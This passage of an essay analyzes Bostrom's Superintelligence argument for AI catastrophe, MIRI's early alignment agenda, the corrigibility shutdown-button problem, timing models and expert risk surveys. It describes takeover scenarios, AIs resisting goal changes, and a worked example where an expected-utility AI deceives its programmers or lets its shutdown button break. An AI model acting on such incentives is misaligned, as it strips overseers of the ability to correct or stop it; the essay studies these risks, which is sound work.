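5. The first superintelligence could therefore easily, and quickly, cause human extinction.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely intelligent in this sense and still have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal, meaning the only goal it pursues for its own sake. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom thought people underestimated the variety of possible minds. Even two people as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are nearly identical compared with the full range of minds that could exist.

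He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

A more serious objection is that a fully rational being would recognize what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replied in his endnotes that even if this is true, a machine could be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

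The reply defends the thesis by narrowing it to a claim about what is possible in principle. It leaves open whether a machine that learned enough about people to outwit them would, in practice, also pick up some of their values.

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same means. Suppose a superintelligence wants only to count sand. It has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or giving it a different goal, because either would stop the counting. More intelligence, better technology and more resources would all help it count. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom avoided the term because it suggests an urge, and most people feel no urge to pursue some instrumental goals, such as filing a tax return.

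These reasons have exceptions too. An agent might deliberately change its goals so that others will trust its promises. It may also have no use for more intelligence, like the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock. And gathering resources may not be worth the effort if the agent lacks the technology to do it easily, or if equally powerful rivals have already taken them.

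A superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such rivals and probably much better technology. The convergence premise is therefore strongest when the first-mover premise is true, so someone who doubts that one AI would get far ahead should also be less sure that an AI would gather resources without limit.

### Goals that look safe

Bostrom described two ways in which disaster could follow even if programmers chose a goal that seemed more sensible than counting sand.

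In *perverse instantiation*, the AI achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers would hate. They tell it to make people smile, and it paralyzes everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If they add a rule against interfering with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The AI may understand what the programmers meant, but its goal is the one they wrote down.

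In *infrastructure profusion*, the AI converts huge amounts of matter into equipment for pursuing a goal that would have been harmless on a small scale. Suppose its goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, counts them, and is 99.9999% sure it has succeeded. Counting again with better equipment would make it 99.99999% sure. The gain is less than one in a million, but if nothing in the goal counts against using up the Earth, the AI has a reason to pursue that gain. It never has a reason to stop, because it can never be completely certain.

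Asking for anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips does not help, since the AI still can't be certain that it hit the range. Letting it accept the first plan with at least a 95% chance of success may also fail, because the first such plan it thinks of might be the one that maximizes the chance of success, and it would then build the equipment anyway.

Both examples involve an AI that tries to satisfy one criterion and gives no weight to side effects. Bostrom acknowledged that the paperclip maker would carry on unless it had a special kind of motivation system or a goal that penalized large effects on the world. The examples therefore show that one natural way of building an AI is dangerous, but not that every way is. Bostrom mainly claimed that people could much more easily convince themselves they had found a safe goal than find one.

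### What "default" means

Bostrom presented the argument as a reason to fear that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence. He soon qualified "default" by writing that the first superintelligence may have some random or simplistic goal "absent a special effort".

Bostrom used "default" in the same way in chapter 14, on a different subject. He wrote that the "default outcome" for people now alive is that almost all of them will be dead within a century. He was arguing that a successful superintelligence could probably prevent this, so he can't have meant that it was bound to happen.

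How likely people are to avoid a default outcome is a separate question. Bostrom called the difficulty of making a superintelligence do what its makers want the *control problem*. Let *d* be the risk of catastrophe if it remains unsolved, and let *s* be the chance that the makers of the first superintelligence have solved it in time. If a solution removes the danger completely,

P(catastrophe given superintelligence) = (1 − *s*) × *d*

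If *d* is 90%, the risk is 81% when *s* is 10% and 18% when *s* is 80%. Catastrophe is the default outcome in both cases, but in the second it probably won't happen.

Bostrom did not put a number on *s*, but he presumably did not think the control problem hopeless, since he spent several chapters on it. He divided the methods of control into two groups. *Capability control* limits what an AI can do, for instance by sealing it off from the outside world. *Motivation selection* shapes its goals. Betz reads Bostrom as arguing that only motivation selection has a chance of preventing a takeover, because a superintelligence would find ways around barriers that people thought secure. Bostrom was a little less dismissive of capability control than this reading suggests, and thought even a weak safeguard could be worth adding to a stronger one.

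One of Bostrom's suggestions was to build several *oracles*, AIs that only answer questions, with slightly different designs and no way to communicate with each other. People would see an answer only if all the oracles gave the same one. An oracle trying to mislead people could do so in many ways, and the others would probably not choose the same way, so agreement would be some evidence that the answer was true.

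Bostrom was more interested in *indirect normativity*, in which programmers give the AI a procedure for working out human values instead of trying to write them down. They might tell the AI to achieve whatever people would have wanted it to achieve if they had thought long and hard about it. The AI would then do most of the difficult philosophical work.

Bostrom hoped this approach would tolerate some mistakes. If programmers got the starting conditions approximately right, the AI might eventually arrive at the intended goals. He wrote that an imperfect superintelligence with sound fundamentals "would gradually repair itself".

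That is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky's fragility argument, in which leaving out a single value can ruin the future. The two are compatible if the AI has a reason to correct its mistake. An AI whose final goal is to do what people would want on reflection has a reason to correct a false belief about what that is, but it has no such reason if the final goal itself is wrong.

Brundage noted that Bostrom had not developed any of the better solutions in enough detail for anyone to implement them soon. The makers of the first superintelligence would need a solution ready before they finished, and they might be in too much of a hurry to use one.

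Bostrom illustrated the last problem with a model of a race between AI teams. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (completely unsafe) to 1 (perfectly safe). Safety work slows a team down, so in a simple version of the model, a team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If two teams each have an ability of 5, the one with the lower safety level wins, so they undercut each other until both choose 0. But if one team has an ability of 8 and knows that the other has 5, it can choose perfect safety and still win by 7 to 5.

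In Bostrom's model, the race became more dangerous when more teams joined and, on average, when teams knew more about one another's ability. A team that knew it was well ahead could feel reassured, but teams that knew they were close together or behind tended to take more risks. A solution to the control problem might therefore exist and go unused, so *s* has to be the chance that the winning team both has a solution and applies it.

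Some of the book's gloomiest sentences are about restraint. Bostrom compared humanity to children with a bomb that any one of them could set off, and thought the chance that they would all put it down "almost negligible". He was predicting that somebody would build superintelligence, not whether they would be able to control it. On control, he wrote only that people were not ready and would not be "for a long time".

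### Bostrom's risk figures

Bostrom gave no probability of catastrophe in chapter 8. In chapter 1 he wrote that an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome seemed somewhat more likely to him than a more balanced one. Read literally, this puts the combined probability of the two extremes above 50%, but it does not show how he divided that probability between them.

In chapter 14, Bostrom considered what people should do if they knew that some future step was certain to cause an existential catastrophe. He wrote that they ought to slow down so that more generations could live first, but added that it would be "overly pessimistic" to be so confident that humanity is doomed. This remark rules out certainty of catastrophe as his view, but is consistent with a risk estimate of either 5% or 70%.

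The percentages attributed to Bostrom from this period are second-hand. About nine years after a lecture on the book, someone recalled that he had put the risk of doom at less than 50%. Someone else thought he had believed in 2014 that it was below 20%. Neither said whether the figure assumed superintelligence would be built, or by what date doom would have to happen.

If either figure is right and was conditional, it suggests he was fairly hopeful about control. With *d* at 90%, a risk below 50% requires a better than 44% chance of solving the control problem in time, and a risk below 20% requires a better than 78% chance. He could also have put the risk from an unsolved control problem below 90%. Either view is consistent with writing a chapter on catastrophe as the default outcome.

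The only relevant figure Bostrom published himself is in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He wrote that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion. The figure covers every kind of existential disaster, including nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology, and has no end date.

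AI's share of the 25% could have been small, since Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence only fourth among the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct. He even recommended developing superintelligence early, because it would help with the other dangers. By 2014 he thought this argument held only if superintelligence would be equally risky whenever it arrived.

His 25% minimum for overall risk is therefore compatible with a figure below 20% for AI risk in 2014. Someone who put the risk from AI at 15% and the risk from everything else at another 15% would be below 20% for AI and above 25% overall.

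### The conclusion without each premise

Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* grants that doom seems highly likely if one accepts Bostrom's premises. Whether it is depends on the probabilities one assigns to his hedged wording. He used "may" for the first-mover advantage, "could easily" for the unfamiliar goals and "would likely" for the gathering of resources.

Suppose those phrases mean 50%, 60% and 80%, each assuming that the previous step has happened. The probability that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. If each means 90%, the probability is 73%. Both figures are estimates of *d*, so they don't count any success with the control problem. They also leave out other routes to catastrophe. A reader can therefore accept every premise as Bostrom words it and still think that catastrophe is unlikely even by default.

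The premises also do different jobs, which becomes clearer if one removes them in turn.

Without the premise of a **first-mover advantage**, no single AI's goals determine the future, and people may be able to correct their mistakes. Bostrom also saw dangers in a world of many powerful AIs. The population might grow until most of its members live at subsistence level, competition might favor minds that have lost whatever people value, and rival powers might fight wars. The argument in chapter 8 does not establish how likely these other kinds of catastrophe are.

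Brundage described two doubts about the fast takeoff that Bostrom thought would make a first-mover advantage likely. Bostrom's account of the takeoff assumes that more effort produces faster progress, but Grace, who used research funding as a measure of effort, found surprisingly little evidence of this. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that intelligence might reach a limit because the problems grow exponentially harder. He thought such a limit might be the reason that animals with larger brains than people, such as elephants and whales, have not become superintelligent. If Bengio is right, machines might match human intelligence and know far more than any person without ever becoming superintelligent, and Bostrom's argument would not apply.

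**Orthogonality.** If high intelligence guaranteed good values, a superintelligence would be safe however carelessly people built it. Few critics need to claim this, because they can accept that any goal is possible and still deny that a dangerous one is likely. A printing press can print any string of letters, but most printed pages make sense because people choose what to print. AI developers also choose what to build, and hardly anyone wants a machine with a goal like counting grains of sand.

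Bostrom answered this with an argument separate from orthogonality. He thought it was much easier to write a program that measures how many digits of pi it has calculated than one that measures human flourishing. A programmer who mainly wanted to get an AI working would therefore be tempted to give it a simple, meaningless goal. The argument was more persuasive when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal by hand. Developers have since trained language models on human writing and rewarded them for being useful, which makes calculating pi a much less natural choice of goal.

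His stronger answer is perverse instantiation. The programmers who ask for smiles mean well and choose a goal related to human happiness, but the result is still terrible. The step from possible goals to likely ones therefore relies less on orthogonality than on how hard it is to specify or teach the right goal, given the fragility of human values. Someone who thinks developers can teach an AI roughly the right values, and that this is good enough, can fully accept orthogonality without being very worried.

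Quillette makes a different objection, that Bostrom treats software as if it were a person. Programmers put goals into programs, but nothing in a running program seeks or wants anything, even if part of the code is called "goal".

Bostrom's argument does not require the program to want anything in the human sense, however. The book's first chapter discusses the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market. One lesson he drew was that a program can keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, such as the assumption that heavy trading means it is easy to find buyers. Quillette concedes that a "zombie superintelligence" could in theory wipe out humanity without hatred or any other feeling, but questions whether anyone can build one, because it doubts that a machine without feelings could value novelty or make genuine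 discoveries.

Without the premise of instrumental convergence, an AI whose goal was to count grains of sand would probably leave people alone. Infrastructure profusion would no longer be a threat either, since it consists of gathering resources without limit. Perverse instantiation would remain, because an AI whose goal is to make people smile has to do something to people whether or not it also gathers resources. The argument would then cover only AIs with badly specified goals that directly concern people.

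Bostrom was unsure how far this premise extends. A superintelligence might suspect that others exist elsewhere, or that it is living in a simulation run by one, and so behave more cautiously in case something more powerful is watching. He wrote that such considerations might be important qualifications, though people did not yet fully understand them.

Quillette suggests that a curious superintelligence might keep the Earth and its people as an "organism lab" while it mined the asteroids. Humanity would avoid extinction, but if people remained specimens permanently, the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost nearly all its potential.

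Bostrom did not list failure to solve the control problem as a premise, but his qualifier "absent a special effort" makes it one. If the makers of the first superintelligence succeed in giving it good goals, the other premises are harmless or even helpful. An AI that wanted what people would want on reflection could use a decisive strategic advantage to protect them from other dangers, and it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to corrupt its goals. Bostrom expected either an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome because the AI would have great power whether or not its goals were good.

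The arrival date affects the argument mainly through *s*, the chance that a solution is ready in time and the winning team uses it.

### Later changes of mind

About a decade after the book, Bostrom discussed his views in an interview with Liv Boeree. According to one viewer's paraphrase, his estimate of existential risk had gone up, at least when he included dangers other than AI, and his expected dates for AI had narrowed toward the near end of his earlier range. He also thought slow and medium-speed takeoffs had become more credible compared with fast ones, though he did not want to overstate any of these changes.

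The change about takeoffs bears most directly on chapter 8, because a slower takeoff weakens the first-mover premise. Earlier arrival dates do not affect the orthogonality or instrumental convergence theses, but they leave less time to solve the control problem.

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that many of the book's points were "probably wrong", and he added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

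## Whether more time to prepare was expected to help, 2013 to 2016

What the pessimists wrote at the time mostly contradicts the idea that they thought the control problem would probably stay unsolved however many years people had. That belief would explain why they combined high risk estimates with late dates, because a distant date would not have reassured them.

The claim that alignment stays hard however long the preparation can mean at least three things:

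- Extra time does not help, because the problem is beyond human ability.
- Extra time would help, but people will waste it.
- Extra time helps, but too slowly to bring the risk low.

People who think the problem is beyond human ability have no reason to care when advanced AI arrives. Those who expect people to waste the time should become more hopeful once serious work starts, and those who think progress is slow should welcome every extra decade, even if it would still leave them worried.

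### A model of preparation time

A simple formula shows how these beliefs differ. It is only an illustration, and none of the researchers used it.

risk = 1 − *c*(1 − e^(−*kT*))

*T* is the number of years of preparation and *k* is the pace of research. If *k* is 0.02, researchers who have not yet solved the problem have about a 2% chance of solving it each year. Their chance of having solved it is then 45% after 30 years and 75% after 70 years. *c* is the chance that the builders of the first superintelligence use a finished solution and it works the first time.

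| Belief | *k* | *c* | Risk if superintelligence arrives in 30 years | Risk if it arrives in 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, and a finished solution always works | 0.02 | 1 | 55% | 25% |
| Steady progress, but a finished solution goes unused or fails half the time | 0.02 | 0.5 | 77% | 62% |
| Progress ten times slower | 0.002 | 1 | 94% | 87% |
| Steady progress, but work starts only 10 years before arrival | 0.02 | 1 | 82% | 82% |
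| Progress ten times faster, but a finished solution goes unused or fails half the time | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Forty extra years cut the risk by more than half if research progresses steadily and a finished solution always works. The extra years make no difference if people wait until superintelligence is ten years away to start the research.

The arrival date also makes no difference if research is very fast but a finished solution fails half the time. Researchers would almost certainly finish within 30 years, and more time after that would not help. A person can therefore think that alignment is a fairly easy research problem and still be pessimistic at any date. The argument that there is only one attempt can lead to this view, because a method that works on every weak system may still fail on the first strong one.

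The model makes the simplifying assumptions that catastrophe is certain without preparation, that research proceeds at a constant pace, and that *c* stays the same. Extra decades might also raise *c*, for instance if governments learned to cooperate and the winning team was less rushed.

### Yudkowsky on slower economic growth

Yudkowsky thought more time to prepare would help. He had told Shulman that he would be relieved if AI arrived late in the century, and in June 2013 he asked on LessWrong whether a weaker world economy might be good news.

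In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that he expected the future to depend on a race between Friendly AI (FAI) and AI with the wrong goals, and that he suspected economic growth helped the latter. He had grown up thinking of growth as a huge part of human welfare, and he still thought so for a world that would simply carry on with steady technological progress.

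His reason was that some research has to happen in sequence. He thought humanity would most likely fail because of the "total serial research depth" of a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how an AI could keep rewriting itself without changing its goals. He also worried, somewhat less, about getting human goals into the AI at all. Both problems seemed to need insights that build on earlier ones, whereas someone who did not care about safety could assemble an AI from many separate pieces and make up for poor understanding with computing power.

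Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety requires ten insights, each of which takes four years and depends on the one before. The safety work then takes 40 years, however many people join in. Suppose also that building an unsafe AI takes 40,000 person-years of work, which researchers can divide freely among themselves. With 1,000 researchers, the unsafe AI also takes 40 years. If a richer economy pays for 2,000, it arrives after 20 years, when the safety work is half done. If a poorer economy pays for only 500, it arrives after 80 years, 40 years after the safety work is finished.

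Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a world in which AI with the wrong goals arrived by default in 2055 instead of 2035. In the illustrative model, with *k* at 0.02 and *c* at 1, those 20 years would lower the risk from 64% to 43%. The percentages are not his, but his preference suggests he expected the extra years to help.

He wanted to know whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to speed up economic growth. He was not proposing that anyone sabotage the economy, and he thought deliberate attempts to slow it would have tiny effects and that many would be risky. He had some ideas for making countries richer, such as a network of robotic electric cars, but felt inhibited about promoting something that would leave everyone worse off if it succeeded.

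One of several objections from readers was that if a slowdown reduces all research in proportion, it only postpones the result. Yudkowsky would have to answer that research would not slow equally, because a few safety researchers could go on thinking at their usual speed while the much larger AI field shrank. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response to his post, describes this difference as a disadvantage for safety work in a faster-paced economy.

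Another reader argued that chip research already had as much money as it could use, while Friendly AI research did not, so extra money might do more for safety. This seems a strong objection for 2013, when Friendly AI research was so small that more people could probably have sped it up, whatever limits a larger field might face. Others thought that a stagnant economy would make people less cooperative and more willing to take risks with technology.

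The harshest critic broke the argument into a long list of claims, gave none of them more than an even chance, and put the probability that all of them were true at less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that almost any event, including the Moon landing, looks impossible if someone divides one route to it into enough steps and leaves out the other routes. He put the odds at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 (67% to 80%) that safety depends on insights that parallelize badly. By then the debate had made him question his conclusion, though he had not given it up.

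### Bostrom on the order of arrival

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also asked whether people should want AI to come later. He first took what he called an impersonal perspective, which gives future generations the same weight as people alive now.

He began with his old reason for haste, that superintelligence could protect people from dangers such as advanced nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not protect them from superintelligence. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 30% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 37% (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). If superintelligence comes first, the total is 30%, because superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology. On this argument, superintelligence should come first even though it is more dangerous.

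But this argument treats the 30% as fixed, and Bostrom saw "several quite strong reasons" to think the risk would fall significantly over several decades. People had only recently recognized the control problem, and most of the best ideas about it were less than about ten years old. Some had appeared while he was writing the book. He thought the field could plausibly advance greatly over the next several decades, and that useful progress might continue for a century or more if the problem was very hard. He also hoped people would become less violent, better at cooperating across borders and better at thinking about distant risks.

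Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid impact, grows with the time people are exposed to it. A *step risk* comes from a single transition, and making the transition faster does not reduce the risk proportionally, just as running twice as fast through a minefield does not halve the danger. He treated the creation of superintelligence as a step risk if the takeoff was fast. The background level of state risk seemed low to him in 2014, so a decade's delay would add little risk and could leave people significantly better prepared.

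Bostrom wrote that the time before an intelligence explosion "may not matter much per se". He argued that if everything in the world sped up equally, including human thought, people would notice no difference and would be just as well prepared when superintelligence arrived. He suggested that progress on the control problem, and the skill available when it was needed, might matter instead.

Bostrom gave an extreme example in which a project creates copies of human brains in software six months before its rivals. If the copies think 100,000 times faster than people, they could work on the control problem for 50,000 years of their own time in those six months. He tentatively favored making people more intelligent, although smarter people would also build AI sooner. He expected greater intelligence to help more with the control problem than with AI research, because he thought the control problem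 would depend more on insight and less on trial and error.

Bostrom also described an argument, which he found in the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's writings, that preparation might start too late whatever the arrival date. According to this argument, society takes a dangerous technology seriously only once a large effort to build it is under way, so people should start building while the technology is still far off to leave more time to prepare. Bostrom did not endorse this. But if people do ignore the danger until the last decade before the technology arrives, an arrival in 2080 is hardly safer than one in 2040.

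### Why MIRI wanted theory decades early

MIRI published a plan for its own preparation on 23 December 2014, announced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014). *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divided the work into three challenges: building an AI that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying good goals, and making sure the AI helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

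Soares and Fallenstein thought tests could not establish that such a system was safe, because powerful searches find solutions that nobody anticipated. In one experiment, a program that imitated evolution had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They wanted people to know in advance exactly what problem an AI was solving and why its method should solve it.

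Soares and Fallenstein compared this with the history of computer chess. In 1836 the writer Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that works through the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but once programmers had Shannon's description, they knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought general intelligence still lacked a theory like Shannon's.

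Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought that poorly understood methods might be enough to produce a superintelligence, but probably not one that people could align. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a revised version of their plan, used this point to explain why anyone should start work on alignment "if smarter-than-human AI is likely to be decades away". It argued that an aligned system needs all the theory a misaligned one needs, plus additional theory that ordinary AI research might never supply.

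They also considered leaving the work to early AIs, and agreed that AIs could do much of it, but only if people could trust the results. For example, an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers could be trusted to improve its own eyesight, since it would want to see better anyway, but not to work out how to stop AIs from deceiving people. Shulman was more hopeful that people could check such work. Their disagreement affects the value of an early start, because the preceding 40 years matter much less if AIs can do nearly all the safety research in the last month.

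Soares and Fallenstein wrote that understanding these problems would help whether smarter-than-human AI came "in ten years or in one hundred years". They worried that people would waste the time, and imagined the "chagrin" of needing a mature theory in a few decades and finding the field no further along than in 2014. They did not forecast how long the theory would take, and in the revised version they were unsure whether anyone could fully solve the problems.

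One LessWrong reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader expected safety and capability to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. If this is right, most useful preparation happens shortly before advanced AI arrives. Much of the alignment research of the 2020s supports this view, because it consists of experiments on language models that nobody could have run in 2014. This suggests that a year of work in 2014 was less useful than a year with a capable model to study, though it does not show that the early theory was useless.

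### A worked problem: the shutdown button

The third of MIRI's challenges led to a problem that looks easy at first. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. They studied the simplest correction, switching the AI off with a button. They wanted an AI that

- shuts down when someone presses the button;
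- does not try to prevent people from pressing it;
- does not try to get people to press it;
- builds other AIs only if they obey the button too;
- otherwise does its job.

The difficulty comes from assuming that the AI chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score. The following example uses the paper's structure with invented numbers. Suppose the AI scores 100 for doing its job, but if its programmers press the button, it shuts down and receives a fixed reward instead. There is a 50% chance that they will press it. Before they decide, the AI can spend 10 points' worth of effort on either deceiving them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarming them, which raises it to 90%.

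| Reward for shutting down | Expected score if it does neither | If it deceives them | If it alarms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | **81** | 9 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | **189** |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |

With no reward for shutting down, the AI does best by deceiving its programmers (0.9 × 90 = 81). With a reward of 200, it does best by frightening them into pressing the shutdown button, and it might deliberately do something harmful to scare them. Soares and colleagues proved that the same incentives arise in general when the reward is too low or too high.

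A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, because the AI does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. Armstrong had developed this idea, which he called *utility indifference*. But the AI then has no reason to maintain the button either. Suppose the button's wire will break unless the AI gives up one point to repair it. If it makes the repair, it expects 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 100, or 99.5. If it lets the wire break, nobody can shut it down and it scores 100, so it lets the wire break. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible AI to repair its safety devices, or at least to report that they were broken.

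Soares and colleagues rejected two other obvious remedies. Programmers could add a penalty for deception, but the AI would still have a reason to mislead them and would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Programmers could instead make the AI uncertain about its goal, so that it learns from people what they want. But if they had told it to find out what gives people the most inner satisfaction, it might conclude that the answer was drugs. It would then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people by switching it off.

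Soares and colleagues still described the problem as "wide-open". They expected alignment to take a long time because the simple proposals failed even on a toy version with one button. But only a handful of people had worked on the problem, and only for a short time, so their failure to solve it is weak evidence about what a large field could do in 30 years.

The result also depends on the assumption that the AI maximizes expected utility. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains that the paper's conclusions follow directly from this assumption and need no exotic ideas about agents. An AI that does not weigh every action by its effect on a single score might not have the problem, or might have a milder form of it.

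### Karnofsky's objection

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, doubted that MIRI was preparing for the right kind of AI, or that anyone could usefully prepare so early. GiveWell (2011) published a conversation between him and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported MIRI. Tallinn hoped that researchers would develop tools such as hidden tripwires that shut an AI down if it misbehaves. He admitted that there was an "unknown gap" between the present and the time when people might need these tools, and Karnofsky replied that this was "exactly my issue".

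In May 2012, Karnofsky argued at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had defended its claims badly and that its work might even increase the risk of a catastrophe. One of his main objections concerned the difference between tools and agents. His example, in a part reproduced in the post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes but has no goal that it tries to achieve in the world. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that much more advanced AI could work the same way and would probably be safer than an agent.

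Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not been answered clearly in the institute's writing. He put the complaint about tools in the second group, and Yudkowsky then wrote a long reply to that complaint alone.

The institute replied that tools have dangers of their own, because a program that recommends the best plan still needs some standard of what is best, and people can't check a plan for curing a disease as easily as a route to the airport. It added that somebody had to study tools, agents and the alternatives carefully enough to know which were safe, and that this was the kind of work it wanted to do. The second point is a fair reason to have such an institute, but it doesn't show that the institute's research on agents would be useful.

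Both sides were partly right about what followed. Early language models mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky imagined, but companies then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by themselves, because agents save people more work.

Karnofsky's objection changes the illustrative model's starting assumption that catastrophe is certain without preparation. Suppose someone thinks that safe tools are likely to come first and puts the risk without preparation at 10% instead. With *k* at 0.02 and *c* at 1, the risk is 5.5% at 30 years and 2.5% at 70. The extra forty years lower the risk by 3 percentage points instead of 30, so a person who thinks AI is fairly safe has much less to gain from a late date.

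### What a delay costs

In 2014 Bostrom pointed out that the case for waiting is weaker for people already alive, since many of them would die before a later superintelligence could help them. He returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considered only the interests of existing people and left future generations for another paper.

He first compared launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Existing people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a risk *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching gives them a longer expected life if

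(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. This does not mean that they should accept such a risk today if they could wait for a lower one. Bostrom therefore also modeled a choice of dates, with the risk falling gradually as safety research advances.

In most cases the best delay in the model was a few years at most. Longer delays were worthwhile when the initial risk was very high and research was slow. If research was extremely slow, waiting reduced the risk so little that it was usually better to go ahead, although never launching was best when the risk was extremely high and hardly fell at all. An early launch was also better when research was very fast, because the danger soon passed. Under many assumptions, Bostrom preferred to move quickly until AI was highly capable and then pause briefly before using it fully.

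In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström described the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in the circumstances. He was 58 and feared that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

How long it is worth waiting depends heavily on whose interests count. In the illustrative model, with *k* at 0.02 and *c* at 1, the risk after 30 years is 55% and is falling by about 1.1 percentage points a year. If existing people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die in a year. Waiting another year therefore reduces their 45% chance of a good outcome by about 2.5% of its value, which is also 1.1 points, so they no longer gain by waiting after about 30 years.

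If someone cares equally about all future generations, and the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, then waiting is worthwhile for about 150 years, by which time the risk from superintelligence is 5%. In 2014, Bostrom gave future generations this kind of weight when he argued for delay. Someone who does this could expect AI in 50 years, think that each of those years would help, and still consider the date a century too early.

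## Surveys with similar dates and lower risk estimates, 2008 to 2016

Most AI researchers who answered surveys in these years expected human-level AI around the middle of the century, as MIRI's researchers and Bostrom did. They thought catastrophe much less likely, so they can serve as a rough comparison group. They answered before anyone had built a capable language model, and their dates are not current forecasts.

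### Two conference polls, 2008 and 2011

In July 2008, people at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The median was also 5% for nanotechnology weapons, 4% for wars of all kinds and 2% for the worst engineered pandemic. For extinction from any cause, it was 19%.

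The 5% is an unconditional risk, and the questionnaire did not ask how likely superintelligence was to arrive by 2100. If participants put that chance at one half, their conditional risk was 10% (0.05 / 0.5). At a 90% chance of arrival it was under 6%, and at 25% it was 20%. To reach even the bottom of the 65% to 85% range that Muehlhauser later reported for worried people, they would have had to give superintelligence less than an 8% chance of arriving this century. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.)

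The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was 5%, the same as for extinction. For nuclear war, the medians were 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. Participants seem to have assumed that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. This is close to MIRI's view that nobody would get a second attempt, but participants thought such a disaster was much less likely than MIRI did.

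Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant them as zero. They also warned about known biases, such as judging a danger by how easily one can picture it.

FHI polled another conference in January 2011, and this time also asked about dates. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, from about 41% of participants. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. Respondents gave most weight to extremely good and extremely bad consequences, and many gave a lot of weight to both.

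Sandberg and Bostrom also found that people who gave later dates for a 10% chance of AI were much more likely to expect neutral consequences (a correlation of 0.8), which is some evidence that dates and expected stakes are linked. They reported no significant correlation between dates and extremely bad consequences. But the sample was only 35 people, and a correlation between dates and catastrophe would have needed to be stronger than about 0.55 to pass their significance test.

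### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, partly to supply figures for *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists, who were often critical of claims that progress would be easy;
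- participants in two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), most of them technical researchers who wanted the field to aim directly at general AI;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers;
- the 100 most-cited living AI researchers.

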